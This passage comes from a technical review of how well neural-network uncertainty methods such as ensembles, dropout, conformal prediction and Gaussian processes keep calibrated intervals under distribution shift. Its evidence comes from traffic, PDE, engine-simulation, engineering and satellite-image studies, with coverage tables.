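| Output | Rail: early March | Rail: stay-at-home | Rail: October | Ridesharing: early March | Ridesharing: stay-at-home | Ridesharing: October |
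|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.5% | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Truncated normal | 95.6% | 95.2% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% |
| Laplace | 97.0% | 98.7% | 96.1% | 96.5% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| Ensemble of five | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

Coverage of the rail intervals barely changed, partly because the network's inputs reflected the collapse in demand within hours. They included demand over the previous hour and a half and at the same time a week earlier. The intervals narrowed from roughly 40 trips to 17, much less than demand fell.

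But the rest of the distribution was badly wrong. Wang and colleagues also measured the average gap between the predicted and observed cumulative probabilities. For rail, this gap rose from 2–5 percentage points in early March to 18–26 points under the stay-at-home orders. The rail forecasts were off by 93–105% of average demand, so they were about as accurate as predicting zero trips everywhere, which would be off by exactly 100%.

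The outer interval probably kept its coverage because demand fell rather than rose. The number of trips cannot go below zero, so an interval that starts at zero misses only when demand exceeds its upper limit, which is less likely when forecasts are too high. A sudden surge in demand would have been a harder test. By October, the gap for rail had returned to 2–6 points, although the networks had not trained on any pandemic data.

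Pooling five networks made almost no difference. In the stay-at-home weeks, the ensemble's rail intervals were 16.1 trips wide, compared with 16.4 for the single network with a normal output distribution. The five networks' predictions evidently did not differ much more during the pandemic than in an ordinary week. Wang and colleagues also tried MC dropout, but its intervals covered only 30–40% of outcomes before the pandemic, and they left it out of the later tests.

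### Physical simulations outside the training range

Ensembles did better in a test on physical equations. In *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) trained neural operators, which are networks that learn to map an equation's settings to its solution. One task was the flow of heat along a line. The parameter for how fast heat spreads was between 1 and 5 in the training examples and between 7 and 8 in the hardest test.

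One study compared an ensemble of ten networks with MC dropout, a variance output and a Bayesian approximation for the last layer. In its heat example, only the ensemble's interval, three standard deviations either side of the mean, contained the true solution. The other methods gave narrow intervals around inaccurate predictions.

Mouli and colleagues traced the ensemble's disagreement through its layers. The ten networks represented the same input differently in their internal layers. For familiar inputs, the last layer turned these representations into nearly the same answer, because training had required it to. For unfamiliar inputs, training had not enforced this agreement, so the differences reached the output.

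This setting favours ensembles because the equations have one exact solution and no random noise, so all of the uncertainty is about the model. The main score was also lenient, because it is calculated after multiplying all the stated standard deviations by a common factor, chosen so that 95% of the errors fit within the intervals. It measures how well the rescaled widths match the errors, so an ensemble would get the same score even if its original intervals were ten times too narrow. On the heat equation, the ensemble scored 0.05 and the other methods about 0.8, where 0 is best. This shows that the ensemble identified the inaccurate regions, but not that its intervals were wide enough.

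Some uses of a forecast need only the relative sizes of its variances to be right. For example, physical laws often fix a total, such as the amount of heat, and a forecast that violates it needs correcting. Mouli and colleagues correct each location in proportion to its predicted variance. If the total over two locations is 10 units too high and their variances are 9 and 1, the correction removes 9 units from the first and 1 from the second. Variances of 900 and 100 would give the same result.

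When the relative size is wrong, the correction makes the forecasts worse. For an equation describing flow through porous material, correcting the forecasts with a variance output increased the squared error by 1,300% even under a small shift. With an approximate ensemble that needs less compute than a full one, the correction reduced errors by up to 34% across the tests. The members of this ensemble share all layers except the last, and a term in the training loss pushes the weights of their last layers apart. Mouli and colleagues made this term as strong as they could while keeping the error on familiar data within 10% of the best. They call that tolerance arbitrary, and it helps determine how much the members disagree, so there is no reason to expect the disagreement to match the errors in size.

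### An engine that departs from its training run

*UQ-SHRED* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage and compared all the main families of methods on the same base network. The task was reconstruction rather than forecasting. The network used recent readings from 16 sensors to estimate the current pressure and temperature along a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which a combustion wave travels around a ring. It was trained on one simulated ignition and tested on two others with different starting conditions, one close to the training run and one further away.

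Gao and colleagues' method, UQ-SHRED, feeds random numbers into the network and trains it on the energy score. The dropout model included a noise term, and each of the ensemble's ten networks had a variance output. The table gives the coverage and mean interval score (MIS) of 95% intervals, averaged over ten random starts.

| Method | Coverage: closer run | Coverage: further run | MIS: closer run | MIS: further run |
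|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 93.2% | 80.4% | 1.13 | 2.10 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.4% | 88.5% | 0.74 | 1.41 |
| Normal output | 89.5% | 74.6% | 0.92 | 1.89 |
| Quantiles with conformal correction | 97.1% | 86.5% | 1.68 | 2.54 |
| Split conformal | 96.5% | 90.9% | 2.17 | 3.04 |
| UQ-SHRED | 96.0% | 91.0% | 0.86 | 1.34 |

Every method lost coverage. The single normal output lost 15 points, the most of any method, and dropout lost 13. Split conformal prediction kept almost the same coverage as UQ-SHRED, but its MIS was more than twice as high, partly because it uses the same interval width at every location.

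UQ-SHRED had the best coverage and MIS on the further run, even though its intervals were only 2% wider than on the closer run and its errors were 24% larger for pressure and 30% larger for temperature. Its 50% intervals contained 69% of outcomes on the closer run and 56% on the further run. Coverage of the ensemble's 50% intervals also fell, from 85% to 62%. Both methods look better calibrated under shift partly because their intervals had been too wide, and larger errors brought coverage closer to 50%.

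The ensemble also had a better CRPS than UQ-SHRED on both runs, so UQ-SHRED's main advantage is that it needs one network instead of ten. Across five test runs, UQ-SHRED's MIS rose more slowly with difficulty than the ensemble's, but the ranges for the two estimated slopes, 5.1 ± 1.8 and 6.9 ± 1.2, overlap.

An ablation in the same study tests the training objective more cleanly than the weather models did. Gao and colleagues kept the network and its random input but replaced the energy score loss with squared error. Coverage was then 56.5% on the closer run and 44.5% on the further one. The noise came from an extra input, not dropout, but the result supports the view that the loss largely determines whether randomness produces useful spread.

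In another experiment, the networks trained on the first half of the ignition and estimated the second half. Across different random starts, the estimates from ordinary networks had 3.3 times the variance of those from UQ-SHRED networks. Gao and colleagues count the closer agreement among UQ-SHRED networks as robustness. It may also be a drawback, because an ensemble of networks that extrapolate alike gives less warning when all of them are wrong.

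### Wider, but not wide enough

The work of Lawal and colleagues shows the difference between wide intervals and well-ordered ones most clearly. It is not about forecasting, but it compares milder and more severe shifts. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, such as the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant. Under a soft shift, the test cases came mostly from one end of a variable's range but still overlapped with the training data. Under a hard shift, five datasets required extrapolation, for example to concrete older than any in training. In the other two, the inputs resembled the training data, but their relation to the outcome had changed.

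The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals. The last column gives their average width under the hard shift, as a share of the whole range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 27% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
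| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Gaussian process with conformal correction | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

The dropout networks and the ensemble all had variance outputs, so a missing noise term does not explain their low coverage. Dropout's slight lead over the ensemble means little, because a statistical test showed no systematic difference between the methods' interval scores under the hard shift.

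The Gaussian processes kept the most coverage because they are designed to become more uncertain farther from the data. How fast their uncertainty grows depends on a smoothness assumption that cannot be checked against the training data. On a dataset of ship turbines, one such assumption gave full coverage, but the intervals were twice as wide as the entire range of outcomes and so useless in practice.

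The ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger (median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets), but they covered only 60% of outcomes. The rainfall example has the same pattern. If errors grow fivefold and widths only double, the order of the forecasts is unchanged, but a 95% interval covers about 57% of normally distributed errors.

Ranking forecasts correctly by uncertainty is still useful. A traffic control centre could send the forecasts with the widest intervals to a person for checking. But a reservoir manager who needs the chance of 80 mm of rain cannot get it from an ensemble that only ranks days by risk. Multiplying all the interval widths by the right factor might fix this, but finding that factor requires observed outcomes from the new conditions.

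Extrapolation reduced coverage much more than a changed relation between inputs and target did. Average coverage over the methods that always give an interval was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two. In one of those two, which is similar to the pollution tests described earlier, models trained on data from before December 2004 estimated carbon monoxide from the readings of a cheap sensor on an Italian street. In winter, at most 1.6% of readings were outside the earlier range on any one input, but the cold and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its readings related to carbon monoxide. In one run, the deep ensemble's coverage was between 77% and 84% in every month from December to March. The four methods tracked over time had covered 93–97% of held-out hours from before December, so those earlier results did not indicate that coverage would fall.

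Tuning on familiar data did not help under the hard shift. Improvements on validation data correlated with improvements without a shift (rank correlation 0.33) and under the soft shift (0.40), but barely with improvements under the hard shift (0.04).

Weather forecasting has a better result for unusual values. In the test by Wessel and colleagues, GenCast and FGN both gave roughly the right probabilities of extreme heat, perhaps partly because they were trained on global data. A record temperature for one town can be ordinary elsewhere, and the network uses largely the same weights everywhere, so a local record need not require extrapolation. A much warmer climate, though, would bring heat unlike any in the data.

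### Corrections fitted before the change

The temperature scaling factor stays fixed after fitting. If the errors later double while the network's predicted spread stays the same, the factor will be half what it should be.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration in models that classify satellite and aerial images, so it is supporting evidence from outside forecasting. The study added simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise at five levels of severity. For models pretrained on such imagery, temperature scaling left the gap between confidence and accuracy almost unchanged under the third level of cloud, at 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

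Deep ensembles helped somewhat, but not reliably. For one model, pooling reduced the gap by 0.026 at the third cloud level and increased it by 0.027 at the fifth. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images.

Even the ranking of cases by confidence became less useful for identifying risky ones. On clear images, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. This benefit shrank to nothing as the corruption worsened, and for the most overconfident models, setting those cases aside lowered accuracy on the rest. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the internal signals of these models change too little when the image degrades, so the final layer receives little evidence of the degradation. The models whose signals changed least did tend to be more overconfident,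 but the evidence is correlational, and one model with similarly stable signals was the least overconfident of all.

A weighted form of conformal prediction can correct for a new mix of inputs if the mix is known. It gives more weight to past errors from situations that are becoming common. In the example with wet and dry days, wet days rise from 20% to 70% of the total, so each past wet day gets a weight of 3.5 and each dry day 0.375. The cost is a smaller effective sample,

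$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of past case $j$. With 100 past days, of which 20 were wet, this gives about 39. If the new case resembles the past so little that its own weight dominates the total, the method returns an infinite interval, which amounts to declining to forecast.

In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, weighted conformal prediction stayed calibrated under the soft shift, covering 95% of the cases for which it made predictions and 91% in the worst subgroup. When it had to extrapolate, it abstained 98% of the time. Abstaining is the right response, but a forecasting service that must issue a number every hour would need another method for those cases. The few predictions it did make were not always reliable. For old concrete, it made predictions in 3% of cases and covered 67% of those.

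Reweighting the inputs cannot correct for a change in how they relate to the outcomes. Adaptive conformal prediction can eventually restore average coverage after such a change, but only once outcomes from the new conditions arrive, so it doesn't help with the first forecasts.

One of the engineering datasets contains repeated measurements from many aircraft engines. When Lawal and colleagues fitted a split conformal correction to engines held back from training, it covered 96% of outcomes for new engines. When they fitted it to other measurements from the training engines, coverage fell to 90%, because a model's errors are smaller on engines it was trained on. By the same reasoning, if a model will forecast for new road sensors or river gauges, its calibration data should come from whole sites held back from training.

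### Forecasting with a memory of similar situations

A model can check how closely the present resembles the past, rather than rely on the spread to widen by itself. *When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a model called REMIND and tests it on spatiotemporal forecasts. For each forecast, REMIND retrieves the most similar recent histories from its training data and what happened next. One branch of the model adjusts those outcomes to the present, while the other predicts from the current readings and uses their differences from the retrieved cases as a correction.

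A learned weight $g$ between 0 and 1 combines the branches. It tends to be high when the retrieved histories are close to the present and led to similar outcomes, and low when they are distant or led to very different ones. The variance of the combined forecast follows from the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=g\,\sigma_{\text{mem}}^2+(1-g)\,\sigma_{\text{dev}}^2+g(1-g)(\mu_{\text{mem}}-\mu_{\text{dev}})^2$$

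Here $\mu_{\text{mem}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{mem}}^2$ are the mean and variance from the memory branch, and $\mu_{\text{dev}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{dev}}^2$ are those from the other branch. Suppose the memory branch predicts a mean of 50 km/h and the other branch predicts 30 km/h, each with a standard deviation of 4 km/h. The combined standard deviation is 10.8 km/h with $g=0.5$, 7.2 km/h with $g=0.1$, and 4 km/h with $g=0$.

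Disagreement between the branches therefore adds the most uncertainty under a moderate shift. Under a severe shift, when the model stops using its memory, the spread again depends on a single branch's variance output, which has to extrapolate. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limited value when nothing similar has happened before.

REMIND forecast daily flow in seven river basins, traffic at 581 sensors and wind speed at 103 locations. It used 12 time steps to predict the next 12, and the final fifth of each dataset was the test period. On all three datasets, REMIND had the lowest CRPS of nine probabilistic models. Its CRPS was 13% below the next best for rivers, 2% for traffic and 16% for wind.

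Much of this improvement came from better point forecasts. For wind, REMIND's average error was 17% lower than the model with the next-best CRPS, which is enough to explain the whole difference in CRPS. For traffic, its average error was 7% lower but its CRPS was only 2% lower, so its distributions may have been less well calibrated than the other model's. River flow was the only case where CRPS improved clearly more than the average error, which was 5% lower.

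Lv and colleagues show that checking for similar past situations can improve forecasts as conditions drift. They report neither coverage nor interval widths, so it remains unclear whether REMIND's intervals widen enough when conditions change sharply. They also do not include MC dropout or a deep ensemble.
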